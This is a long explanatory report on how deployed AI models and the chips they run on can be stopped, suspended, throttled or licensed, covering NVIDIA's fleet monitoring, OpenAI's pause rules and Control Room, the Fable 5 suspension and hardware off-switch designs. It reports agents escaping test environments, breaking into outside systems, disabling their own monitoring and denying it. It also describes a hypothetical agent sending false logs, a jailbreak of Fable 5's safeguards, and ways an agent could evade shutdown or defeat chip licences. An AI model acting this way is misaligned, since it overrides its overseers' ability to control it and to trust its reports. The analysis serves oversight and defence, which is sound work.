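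Existing chips may not need new hardware for a basic location check. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports a rudimentary prototype on H100s and suggests that manufacturers could deploy the method through a firmware update. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some form of location verification on exported chips. The check needs a network connection, but some AI developers want to disconnect their most sensitive machines from the internet.

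### NVIDIA's fleet-monitoring software

NVIDIA sells the chips that most of these proposals concern. Its monitoring software has moved from an optional maintenance tool towards a condition of doing business. In December 2025 NVIDIA announced an opt-in service that customers would install themselves to track power use, temperatures and errors across their GPUs. It made the service generally available in May 2026, free of charge, as Fleet Intelligence.

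In November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region had to enrol to get official partner status. On 30 November NVIDIA announced that it would require all "neocloud" providers (companies specialising in AI computing rental) outside the United States to use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for US export audits. NVIDIA says the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. It has not given a start date or the exact method of the location check, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). When the service was first announced, PC Guide, citing Reuters, described a location estimate based on signal delay to NVIDIA's servers, about as accurate as locating a device by its internet address.

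Fleet Intelligence is an in-band tool, even though it takes low-level readings. Its agent (an ordinary monitoring program, not an AI model) runs on the host's operating system and sends data to NVIDIA's cloud. It can only read, so it cannot slow or stop a GPU. Anyone with root on the host can remove it, and a smuggler would never install it. The new requirement helps mainly because a registered chip that stops reporting will now prompt questions. But a chip may also stop reporting because it failed or the customer replaced it, which is presumably why NVIDIA will continue to inspect sites in person.

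Fleet Intelligence covers older chips less fully. It can monitor an H100 GPU but not attest it, and it does not support the A100's generation. According to Tom's Hardware, the smuggled hardware that the research group C4ADS traced included both GPUs.

Knowing where a chip is also doesn't show who is using it. A Chinese company can rent a GPU in Malaysia over the internet without moving it, and the GPU would pass every check described here.

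### What customers would reveal

Readings from a management controller normally stay with the operator. Fleet Intelligence sends them to the chip maker, and the workshop's proposals would send some to a government, so what they expose matters more.

A delay measurement reveals the least. CNAS points out that it gives a maximum distance, but not a precise address or any information about what the chip is doing. For exported chips this seems a good trade-off, since the buyer has usually declared a location already.

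Detailed telemetry is more sensitive. It contains no prompts or weights, but from months of data on how hard each GPU is working, a rival could learn when a laboratory began a large training run, how many chips it used and whether the run kept failing. NVIDIA supplies many companies that compete with one another, so a leak from its service could expose several of them at once. NVIDIA has published the agent's source code, so customers can check what it collects, but they have to trust NVIDIA about what happens to the data afterwards.

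The contents of a training run are the hardest thing to check. A regulator that wanted proof that a developer had left weapons research out of its training data could read the data. O'Gara and colleagues would instead run the check inside a trusted execution environment, which would release only the answer. They list doing this across many GPUs as an open research problem. They also warn that a regulator with too much information and too much power to restrict chips could obstruct legitimate business or infringe on personal freedoms.

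Some companies will accept the exposure if it gets them chips. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a hardware supplier with customers in Malaysia, complained that new US export rules added another layer of compliance for honest customers. He said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped those customers get approval.

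## What it means to stop, suspend or slow a deployed model

Suppose the company with eight servers finds that its complaints agent is copying customer records, and someone has to stop "the AI". "The AI" could mean the agent's session, one running copy of the model, the service that all eight servers provide together, or every copy of the weights. A command that stops one of these may not affect the others.

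A session is one run of an agent, made up of its program, its instructions and the record of what it has done so far. A running copy is a set of weights loaded into the memory of particular accelerators, where it can answer anyone's requests. The service is the model that users reach through a name and an address, however many copies are running. The weights are files that stay on disk after the last server has shut down.

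| Target | What can stop it | What can start it again |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's session | The application, by ending the program; identity systems, by revoking credentials; the serving software, by refusing its requests | A restart of the program, a new identity, or another agent that finds its notes |
| One running copy | The serving software, the operating system, or the management controller, by cutting power | Scheduling software, or anyone who can switch the server on |
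| The whole service | The gateway in front of the copies, or the controllers of all the servers | Whoever runs the gateway or the servers |
| Every copy of the weights | No single layer | Anyone with one copy and enough accelerators |

Suspending a model is easier to reverse than stopping it. A suspended session keeps its working memory and can resume where it left off. A suspended copy of the model keeps its weights loaded, so it can answer again almost at once, whereas a copy that has lost power has to reload them from disk, which can take minutes for a large model. Slowing keeps everything running at reduced speed.

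### Cutting the power to one server of eight

If an administrator cuts the power to the third server, where the agent's program runs, the company's scheduling software can undo the stop by restarting the agent elsewhere. The scheduler keeps a list of the programs that should be running, in this case eight copies of the model and one complaints agent. Suppose it marks a server as lost after a minute without the regular signal that every server sends. Since the complaints agent is on the list but no longer running, the scheduler starts it on the fifth server. It cannot replace the missing copy of the model, because no server is free for another copy. The scheduler cannot distinguish an emergency shutdown from a failed power supply, and the company installed it to restart programs after a failure.

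The new agent's behavior depends on why the old one misbehaved. If a malicious customer hid instructions in a complaint, that complaint may still be in the queue for the new agent to read. If the old agent saved its progress to a database, the new one may continue copying from the ten-thousandth record, and the power-off would have interrupted the copying for little more than a minute.

To prevent this, the company should remove the complaints agent from the scheduler's list before cutting the power. This fails if the agent has taken over the scheduler, because it could put itself back on the list. The company would then have to shut down the scheduler as well, and perhaps all eight servers. Some cluster software can also send power-on commands to the controllers, so an administrator would need to disable that function.

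Shutting down the third server also affects people who have nothing to do with the agent. Other replies on that server break off mid-sentence. An employee in a chat window can ask again, but another agent may have issued a refund without recording it, and might issue it a second time after a restart. The other seven servers also have to take on the extra load. If all eight were 80% busy, the seven would run at about 91%, which is tolerable. If all eight were 90% busy, the seven would need to run at 103%, and the queue would grow until demand fell.

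Investigators also lose records in a forced power-off. An operating system usually holds new data in memory and writes it to disk in batches, often some seconds later, so any data not yet written is lost. That includes the last log entries before the shutdown, which may be the most useful. Any program that the agent ran without saving it to disk disappears too.

The company can limit these losses by continuously sending its logs to another machine. It can also disconnect the server from the network before cutting its power, which stops the copying but leaves the memory available for inspection. In July 2026, after OpenAI's own agents had compromised an internal software-package service, its responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and preserved the service's storage, so the stop did not destroy the evidence.

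### OpenAI's alert and pause procedure

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's monitors examine an agent's actions and written reasoning, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. Under a rule introduced after the incident, staff must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes of being paged, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

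News summaries tend to give only the half-hour that responders can remain undecided before they must pause the agent. In its technical report, OpenAI sets a separate goal of sending the notification within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. An agent could therefore run for an hour before the rule required anyone to pause it, even if every step met its target, though responders may end the activity sooner.

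The rule is useful mainly because of its default. About two weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity. On-call staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that there was no need to stop it. If such an alert now counted as severe, that explanation would not be enough to let the test continue, because the alert had detected real activity and was not a false positive.

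The procedure still depends on someone responding to the alert. OpenAI says it is working on infrastructure to end a test automatically if nobody responds within a short time, a step towards its goal of fully autonomous shutdown. Automation would remove the delay, but a false alarm would then stop legitimate work with no one to overrule it.

OpenAI applies the required monitoring to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and to evaluations, if they involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the more powerful Astra, it monitors all inference with tools. The monitoring mostly finds nothing wrong, and the company estimates that it uses about 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors.

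There is some evidence that the alerts are fast. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a model reached the live internet during training in September 2026. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going. When OpenAI replayed July's Hugging Face incident with its new monitors, they raised an alert around 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the Hugging Face breach. The replay is weaker evidence than the September case, because OpenAI already knew what had happened in July when it improved its monitoring.

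An agent may also interfere with the monitors, and a procedure that starts with an alert won't run if they fail to send one. In October, ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that agents had weakened OpenAI's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them later denied it.

### Refusing a job's requests to the model

In November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that can cut off a research job's access to a model. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes how it works.

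A researcher's job registers with Control Room and receives an identifier that links the job to an approved safety case. The job attaches this identifier to every request it sends to a model. Before answering, the inference engine (the serving software) checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. If a person or a monitoring system has stopped the job, Control Room denies permission and the engine refuses the request. A stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect, because the system stores recent permissions for a short time to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI wants to eliminate this delay.

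A similar check would solve the company's restart problem more neatly than a power-off. All eight copies of the model would consult the same service, so the agent would get no answers whether it ran on the third server or the fifth, and employees could keep using the model. The company would have to prevent a restarted agent from registering again under a new identifier.

However, the job's own code keeps running after the stop. If the complaints agent had already written and started a script to copy the database, the script could finish without further output from the model. The company would still have to revoke the credentials or end the program. The check is also an in-band control, because it relies on software in the inference engine. An agent with root access on a server might be able to remove it there.

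If Control Room fails, model output stops, so an agent cannot escape control by crashing the service. Guillotine's heartbeats share this default and its drawback.

OpenAI has deployed Control Room across its research infrastructure, where it says the need is greatest. The company says the system that serves its models to customers is more centralised and already has tools for quick shutdowns, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI Deploys 'Control Room' Kill Switch to Halt Models in 35 Seconds*, which gives no details of those tools.

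### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A developer that runs its own service can withdraw a model from all its users at once, as Anthropic did in June 2026. It had released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic argued that the technique exposed no unusual capability, because less capable models, including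 some from other developers, could find the same vulnerabilities.

The government's order covered only foreign nationals, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore suspended both models for everyone.

Willison (2026), a software developer, recorded the suspension as a user in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic said it received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute, and the last greeting to get a reply went out shortly before 9:58 p.m. At 9:59 p.m. Anthropic's interface returned a "not found" error, with a message that the model was unavailable and a suggestion to try Opus 4.8, another of the company's models. Willison lost access more than four and a half hours after the order arrived,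 and the change from working to unavailable happened within about a minute.

The error shows that Anthropic's interface was still working but had stopped accepting requests for one model name. A server without power could not have returned a message recommending another model. Neither Willison nor Anthropic mentions anyone switching off hardware, and Anthropic's other models remained available.

The weights also survived the suspension. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June, and Anthropic had restored their access by 30 June, a day before Fable 5 came back. The underlying model was therefore serving some customers while Fable 5 was still suspended. Anthropic also had to restore Fable 5 separately on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and promised only to do so as quickly as possible.

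When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic had replaced the suspension with a much narrower control, a new classifier (a small AI system that screens requests). Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead. The classifier also wrongly blocks more programming requests than before. For most users, this arrangement is better than having no model, but it depends on the classifier recognising the requests it should stop.

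### Copies on other people's machines

Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 because users reached it through services that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. A developer that publishes its weights gives up that control. Anyone can download the files and run the model on their own accelerators without contacting the developer again. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary external drive. Deleting the original does not remove the copies, and the developer may not know how many there are.

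The company in the example can switch off its own eight servers through their controllers. But if it downloaded its model from a public site, thousands of other organisations may be running the same weights, and the company cannot log in to their controllers.

A developer can also lose control of a model whose weights are closed. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a developer licenses its model to a mid-sized firm for private use. The firm trains the model further and runs it as an agent on rented space in a data centre. The agent breaks into several hundred organisations and sends the firm false logs. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the agent or its hardware, so the agent would keep running even if the developer shut down all its own servers.

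Finding such a copy may be harder than finding the site where the developer trained the model. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes much less computing than training one, so the sites that could run it are smaller, more numerous and less visible. Even at a known site, cutting the grid connection may not be enough, since backup power kept data centres running during two recent events. Colgan and colleagues also concede that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

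For these reasons, the security executive Jason Rebholz, in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, compares a universal switch to shutting down the internet globally and advises companies to focus on the agents they control. Ted Lieu's office says the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would let officials order AI firms to shut down dangerous models, but a firm could not shut down copies it no longer holds. Chips that stop working without a current usage licence could in principle stop those copies too, because they would shut down regardless of which model they were running.

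Developers have the most control before a copy of a model leaves their machines. After the July incident, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the internal model mainly responsible and restricted access to model weights more generally. Quarantining the weights prevents new copies from being started, as long as nobody has already taken the files elsewhere.

### Throttling a model inside the GPU

Most of these measures either let a model run at full speed or cut it off. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, a Princeton University study, Ma and Forzani (2026) propose adding circuits to a GPU that could slow a model while it is running. They argue that an operator will often suspect misbehaviour without being certain, and that a full shutdown is too disruptive a response to a suspicion. Slowing the model gives staff more time to investigate. Anyone who wanted the old speed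 back would have to switch to a smaller and weaker model, which Ma and Forzani regard as a success.

Operators can already slow a GPU by capping its power or lowering its clock frequency, but this tends to slow every program on the chip. Ma and Forzani found controls in the GPU's memory system that slow language models much more than other programs.

Each of a GPU's many cores has a small, fast store called shared memory. The cores also share a larger store, the L2 cache, which holds recently used data for quick access. The model's weights are in the GPU's main memory, which is larger still but slower. They travel from main memory through the L2 cache to the cores, and Ma and Forzani's four controls restrict this path in different ways.

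The chip would reduce the size of its L2 cache by no longer placing new data in some of the cache's 16 sections, leaving two in use at the strongest setting. It would increase the cache's latency by holding each incoming request for a set number of clock cycles before the cache could process it. A third control would limit bandwidth by allowing the cache to send only one reply in each fixed interval. The last control would act inside the cores, reducing the number of shared memory banks a core can read at the same time from the normal 32 to as few as four.

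Ma and Forzani tested the controls in AccelSim, a cycle-by-cycle GPU simulator, which they set up to resemble NVIDIA's A100. They simulated the large matrix multiplications that take up most of a language model's running time. The table shows how much performance fell when a control cut its resource to one eighth or, for latency, raised the delay eightfold.

| Control | Loss when processing a prompt | Loss when generating a reply | Time for prompt processing to settle | Added flip-flops |
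|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 cache size | 80% | 3% | About 57 microseconds | 5,120 |
| L2 latency | 3% | 80% | No figure | 10,680 |
| L2 bandwidth | 66% | 19% | 3.5 to 5 microseconds | 10,400 |
| Shared-memory access | 63% | 17% | About 3.5 microseconds | None |

An 80% loss means the same work takes five times as long. A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit, and the A100 has more than 50 billion transistors, so ten thousand extra flip-flops would be a negligible addition. (Two of the designs slightly exceed the "~10K" limit in the paper's abstract.) Ma and Forzani kept the designs small by adapting mechanisms that chip designers already use for other purposes, such as sharing a cache fairly between programs.

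The settling times are converted from figures of 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles, using the A100's frequency of 1,410 MHz. At that frequency, 80,000 cycles take about 57 microseconds; the paper's figure of about 50 milliseconds is an error. Reducing the cache takes longest to take full effect because data already in the closed sections remains usable until new data replaces it. Even so, every control with a settling-time figure would act far faster than any person could decide to use it.

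### Why prompts and replies respond to different controls

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model can process all the tokens in a user's prompt together because they are available from the start. It has to generate the reply one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

In the study's main tests, the model processed 4,096 prompt tokens together. When generating replies, it served 128 requests at a time, adding one token to each. The GPU therefore used each weight it fetched from memory for 4,096 tokens during prompt processing but only 128 during generation, so prompt processing did 32 times as much arithmetic per weight fetched.

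Prompt processing involves so much arithmetic that a core waiting for one piece of data can work on another, so a longer delay at the L2 cache barely slows the work. But the cores also reuse the same data, and a small cache forces them to fetch it repeatedly from main memory. Prompt processing therefore lost 80% of its speed when the cache shrank and 3% when the cache's latency rose.

The results are reversed for generation, which reuses little of the data in the cache and so hardly needs a large one. Generation also does too little arithmetic to keep the cores busy while they wait for data, so each extra delay at the cache leaves them idle.

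How much delay a user would notice depends heavily on which control is used. If a request normally needs one second to process the prompt and 20 seconds to generate the reply, cutting the cache would raise the total from 21 seconds to about 26, and raising the latency would bring it to about 101, with both controls at their strongest settings. For an agent that reads long documents and gives one-word answers, cutting the cache would slow it more.

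Real servers often process prompts and generate replies in the same batch. Ma and Forzani varied the batch from 128 to 4,096 tokens and found that which kind of control worked better changed between 512 and 1,024. This suggests that serving software could weaken the latency control by grouping more requests together. Ma and Forzani argue that software cannot get around the limits, because the programs they tested were already highly optimised. Their argument is persuasive for a fixed batch size, but an operator who expected resistance would probably want more than one control.

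Combining two controls usually slows a model less than their separate effects would predict, because both restrict the same bottleneck. If two controls each halve a model's speed and act independently, together they should leave a quarter of it, but most pairs left more than independence would predict. Some pairs had the opposite result. For example, a smaller cache sends more traffic to main memory, so slowing main memory as well caused a greater loss than the separate effects would predict.

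Ma and Forzani also tested the controls on six other programs, for purposes such as scientific computing, graphics and format conversion. As they wanted, strong cuts generally slowed these programs far less than they slowed the language model. The exception was a scientific program that also relied heavily on shared memory. Disabling some of the GPU's cores, by contrast, slowed nearly everything.

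### From a simulation to the eight servers

No existing GPU contains these circuits. Ma and Forzani used a real A100 only to measure how heavily the workloads used different parts of the chip, and every throttling result comes from the simulator. They estimated the effect on three whole models by adding up the simulated running times of each model's main operations, and the overall pattern was similar. They did not throttle a live service. The A100 is several years old, and they expect the trends to hold on newer chips but say the exact figures may change.

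The study deliberately leaves out the detection of misbehaviour and assumes that another system will decide when to slow the model and send a signal that the chip can verify cryptographically. It also assumes that software cannot reach the controls and that nobody can alter the chip's circuits, even with physical access. These assumptions are reasonable for a study of chip design, but they leave most of the security problem unsolved. For example, if the signal travelled through a management controller, someone with root access to the host might be able to block it by halting the controller.

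Even with a perfect trigger, the eight-server company could not throttle the agent alone, because the throttle distinguishes language models from other programs but not one user of a model from another. The agent's requests share the GPUs with the employees' requests, so everyone on a throttled server would wait longer. Once the third server slowed down, the software in front of the servers would send more requests, including the agent's, to the other seven. The company would have to throttle all eight to slow the agent reliably.

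Slowing the model might still not gain enough time. Suppose the agent needs 40 replies from the model to find and copy the records, at three seconds each. That takes two minutes at full speed and ten minutes at a fifth of the speed, so the agent would still finish well within the half-hour that OpenAI allows its responders. And if the agent has already started an ordinary copying script, throttling the GPU won't slow the script, because it runs on the server's main processor.

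## Chips that stop unless their permission is renewed

A usage licence is a signed, limited permission for a chip to run. A chip that requires one stops when it runs out, unless someone has renewed it. No command has to reach the machine to stop it, whereas cutting a server's power, revoking an agent's credentials and throttling a GPU all start with one.

### Off commands and expiring permissions

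Suppose the company needs a government agency's approval to use its eight servers, and the agency decides that they must stop. If the company refuses, it can block an off command sent to the accelerators, because it owns the building, the cables and the network switches. It can discard the command, unplug the network or shield the room against radio signals, and the accelerators will keep running.

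If accelerators need a usage licence, a company can't keep them running by shielding or disconnecting them. The chips receive no renewals, so they halt once their permission is used up. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) argues that refusing renewal is the only reliable way to turn off a chip remotely, because the chip's owner ultimately controls what information reaches it.

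The company could carry the renewal into a disconnected data centre on a storage device, an idea researchers call "offline licensing". OpenAI's Control Room blocks unauthorised jobs in software, whereas the chip itself enforces a usage licence.

The drawback of this default is that a broken cable, a crashed renewal service or a clerical error will eventually stop a chip, because the chip cannot distinguish them from a refusal. A deliberate stop is also slow, since it takes effect only when the existing permission is used up.

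### How the permission works inside the chip

The most detailed circuit design comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. It would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across an AI chip. Each block would do some small but essential part of the chip's normal work, and would stop doing it without a current licence. A renewal would take five steps:

1. The block generates a random nonce, and the chip sends it out.
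2. The operator forwards the nonce to the authorizer.
3. If the authorizer approves, it signs a licence for that nonce with its private key.
4. The block checks the signature against the authorizer's public key, which the manufacturer has built into the circuit.
5. If the signature is valid for the current nonce, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance.

The allowance is a counter that starts at zero whenever the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation the block performs. When it reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip's work until another valid licence arrives.

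A block might add numbers or route data. In Petrie's simplest example, it sends data left if the address begins with a 0 and right if it begins with a 1. A chip with faulty routing produces faulty results, so an attacker would have to defeat most, perhaps all, of the blocks without disrupting their work.

Petrie treats everything outside the blocks as untrusted, including the circuits that collect the nonces and deliver the licences. An intruder who controlled a server's host or management controller could not forge a licence. The intruder could still stop the accelerators by discarding genuine licences, so the design protects the authorizer better than it protects the operator.

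### Size, data and signatures

Checking a signature takes up most of a block. Petrie cites a compact circuit of about 9,000 logic gates, which at four transistors per gate comes to 36,000 transistors, and rounds the whole block up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors. NVIDIA's H100 has 80 billion, so the blocks would add 0.5%. (Petrie gives this as a share of the chip's area, which is right only if the blocks are packed about as densely as everything else.)

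Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for each block. Experience with smartcards and payment terminals suggests that protecting such a circuit from an attacker who measures or disturbs its power supply takes much more circuitry. But even if each block were five times as large, 10,000 of them would add only 2.5% to the chip's transistor count. Fitting the blocks among circuits that depend on precise timing is probably harder, and Petrie concedes that they could complicate a chip's physical design.

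Each nonce is also small, at 128 bits (16 bytes), but a chip with 10,000 blocks would send out 160 kilobytes of them per renewal. (Petrie's figure of about 10 kilobytes would be enough for several hundred blocks.) If each of the company's eight servers had eight GPUs, a renewal would send about 10 megabytes out of the building. An operator of a disconnected data centre might worry that someone could hide stolen data among the nonces, since they are supposed to look random.

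The authorizer's workload would be much larger. With a million chips, 10,000 blocks per chip and two renewals a day, it would have to sign 20 billion licences daily, or about 230,000 a second, if it signed each one separately. No committee could consider requests at that rate, so it would have to approve groups of chips and leave the signing to machines. Those machines would need constant access to the keys, the most sensitive part of the system. O'Gara and colleagues' workshop also listed checking licences across hundreds of thousands of chips as an open question.

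### Replay, glitching and physical editing

Petrie is mainly concerned with attackers who want to unlock at least 10,000 chips. The expected attacker is a secret project outside government, with perhaps a billion dollars and considerable hardware expertise. A more ambitious goal is to resist a state that attacks openly, has physical access to the chips, may have helped design or manufacture them, and may know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography.

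The easiest attack would be replay, in which an operator resubmits an old licence. The nonce prevents this because an old licence is valid only for an old nonce. Petrie estimates that after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new nonce matches an earlier one is about 1 in 10^25. (The inputs listed in the paper give 3.6 trillion, but the larger total is right for 10,000 blocks per chip.) This estimate assumes the nonces are truly random, so Petrie suggests mixing several sources of randomness. Some blocks could instead use a permanent counter that rises with each licence.

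Glitching means making a chip's check give the wrong result by disturbing the chip's voltage, as Chen and Oswald did with an Intel processor, or by aiming a laser at the chip. Petrie argues that such attacks are unreliable even against a single circuit, and that this attacker would face thousands. The blocks could also run their checks at random moments, so that one disturbance would not affect them all, and reset their allowance to zero if they detected interference.

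A laboratory with the right equipment can also edit a chip physically by cutting or joining individual connections. Petrie would place the security transistors directly beside the ones that do the useful work, so that any edit risked ruining both. If each edit took an hour and had a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the chip, editing 10,000 blocks would take 417 days of continuous work, and only about one chip in 22,000 would survive. Even if editing half the blocks were enough, the work would take seven months and destroy more than 99% of the chips.

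These calculations assume that the attacker must defeat the blocks one at a time. Redundancy gives much less protection against a flaw that all the blocks share, such as an error in the signature check, because the same attack will work on every block. Petrie therefore suggests putting several different designs on the same chip. Some would use other signature methods, including ones meant to withstand quantum computers. Others would replace signatures with secret keys shared in advance, or use no cryptography and require the authorizer to supply randomly chosen parts of a long stored secret.

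Variety would not help if the manufacturer, or someone who had infiltrated it, altered all the designs. Petrie proposes that auditors check the final layout and take apart a sample of finished chips. These checks may not be enough on their own. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) reviewed ways of detecting such changes between design and production and concluded that no single technique is sufficient.

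### Theft or loss of the authorizer's keys

An attacker who stole the authorizer's private key could sign unlimited licences without touching the chips, and every block that relied on the key would accept them. Petrie recommends storing keys in specialised secure hardware, requiring several parties to cooperate to use them, and giving each batch of chips different keys to limit the damage from one theft.

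Losing the keys would be just as serious. If someone destroyed every copy, the affected chips would stop permanently once their allowances ran out. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places, but each backup is another copy that could be stolen.

Both problems are worse because the public key is part of the circuit. This prevents anyone from substituting another key after manufacture, but the authorizer cannot replace it either, so a stolen private key would remain useful for as long as the chips lasted. The manufacturer could build in several public keys and require signatures from more than one, but it would have to decide this before production.

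### How long a licence should last

Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that staff have time to repair a broken connection or deliver the licences by satellite or on a storage device. A longer licence also delays a deliberate stop, because a chip that can keep running through a seven-day outage can also run for seven days after the authorizer has refused to renew its licence.

The allowance counts operations, not hours, so how long it lasts depends on how busy the chip is. Suppose each of the company's accelerators receives a licence at midnight, just as the old one runs out, and the new one covers 24 hours of constant full use. Assume also that all the blocks on a chip are equally busy. The complaints agent starts copying records at 3 p.m., and the authorizer immediately decides to issue no more licences.

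An accelerator running at full load stops at midnight, nine hours later. At half load, it has used only 7.5 hours' worth of its allowance by 3 p.m., and the remaining 16.5 hours' worth lasts another 33 hours, until midnight the following day. An idle accelerator keeps its allowance for as long as it has power, so an operator who expected a refusal could leave some chips idle and use them months later.

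Unused allowances could also accumulate. A chip running at half load that received a full day's licence every midnight would have 15 days of full use in reserve after a month. A limit on the stored allowance would prevent this. Alternatively, the authorizer could issue less to chips that had used less, but it would need reliable reports of each chip's use.

All of these delays would be too long to stop the complaints agent, which needs only minutes to copy the records. Hourly licences would still be slower than OpenAI's half-hour rule for responders, and an hour's network failure could halt an entire data centre. An expired licence also stops every program on the chip, including the ones the employees need. Usage licences are much better suited to stolen or smuggled chips, or to an operator who openly refuses to stop, because there may be no other way to stop the chips in those cases.

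Power failures complicate the choice because a chip's allowance returns to zero when it loses power. If a storm cuts off both the electricity and the network, even a week-long licence gives no protection, since the chips will need new licences before they can restart. But the reset also makes management controllers more useful, because if the company used them to force its servers off, anyone who switched the servers back on would still need new licences to use the accelerators.

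### Licensing existing chips through firmware

New circuits can only go into new chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simpler version that a firmware update might add to chips already in use. The firmware would contain the regulator's public key and count the chip's clock cycles. Each licence would name one chip, allow it a certain number of cycles and carry a serial number. That number would have to be higher than the number on any licence the chip had used before.

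Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles. At the A100's frequency of 1,410 MHz, this would last about 8.2 days if the counter never paused.

The chip has to keep the last serial number when it loses power, but an operator could rewrite ordinary flash memory to make an old licence look unused. Petrie suggests recording each licence in tiny fuses that the chip can blow but nobody can restore. A chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 fuses, one per licence, a chip with a five-year life could receive a licence only every 18 days on average, which would delay a stop. Alternatively, the chip could request a fresh licence with a nonce each time it starts, as in the 2025 design.

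Operators might also save unused licences for later. Before issuing more, the regulator could require attestation that a chip had used its earlier ones.

According to NVIDIA's documentation, the H100 already refuses firmware that the company has not signed and prevents users from reinstalling older versions. Petrie took this as a sign that the chip had the most important features, and estimated that developers could produce a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. The task looked easier than limiting cryptocurrency mining, as NVIDIA did in 2021, because the firmware would not have to detect what the chip was being used for. Petrie thought deployment within 12 months was possible in the best case.

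The whole system depends on one check in one place, which a physical attack could target. Owners also have little reason to install an update that lets somebody else stop their chips. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. That might persuade a cloud company, but not a smuggler, who has no warranty.

### Security modules and FlexHEG

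CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) placed the check in a dedicated security module on each data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless it had current firmware and, where required, a current usage licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would issue this licence, which CNAS calls an operating licence. Petrie argued in 2024 that manufacturers should probably not make licensing decisions, because refusing licences to customers could bring them bad publicity.

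CNAS proposed starting with firmware licences on exported chips, then making tampering visible, and later making the chips resist it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also recommends periodic authorization as a supplement to export controls, one "not intended to achieve perfect security". This standard is reasonable against smuggling, where the aim is to reduce the number of working chips that reach the wrong buyers, but it would be too low for a treaty between rival states.

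Petrie and colleagues' design, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), aims for the higher standard. An AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor, and all the chip's data would pass through this second processor. If someone tried to open the enclosure, a tamper-response mechanism would erase the secret keys inside and could also destroy the chip by blowing fuses. The mechanism would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

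Because the guarantee processor could inspect the chip's work, it could apply more detailed rules than yes or no. For example, it might require a licence only for very large training runs, or let a powerful model run only with certain safeguards. It could also block the chip if the owner failed to install an update every three months. But it could not detect the user's intentions. A search for security flaws, for example, looks the same on the chip whether the user plans to repair them or exploit them.

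Petrie and colleagues also propose limiting the authorizer's power with a "baseline ruleset" of activities that the chip would always allow, even without a licence. These might include work on small clusters and the use of models that the authorities had approved as safe. Most inference chips could then operate without a licence. This would protect ordinary users, but refusing a licence would not stop the complaints agent if the company's model were on the approved list. The authorities might discover a model's dangers only after approving it, and they could not reliably force owners to update the baseline.

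| Design | Where the check happens | Could it work on existing chips? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licence | The chip's firmware | Possibly, if the chip has the right security features | One check to defeat, and owners must install it |
| CNAS security module | A dedicated module on the chip | In part; some existing chips have some of the components | Needs stronger protection against physical attack |
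| Embedded security blocks | Thousands of circuits across the chip | No | A shared flaw or stolen key could defeat many blocks |
| FlexHEG | A second processor in a sealed enclosure | Possibly, in weaker retrofitted versions | One processor handles all the chip's data |

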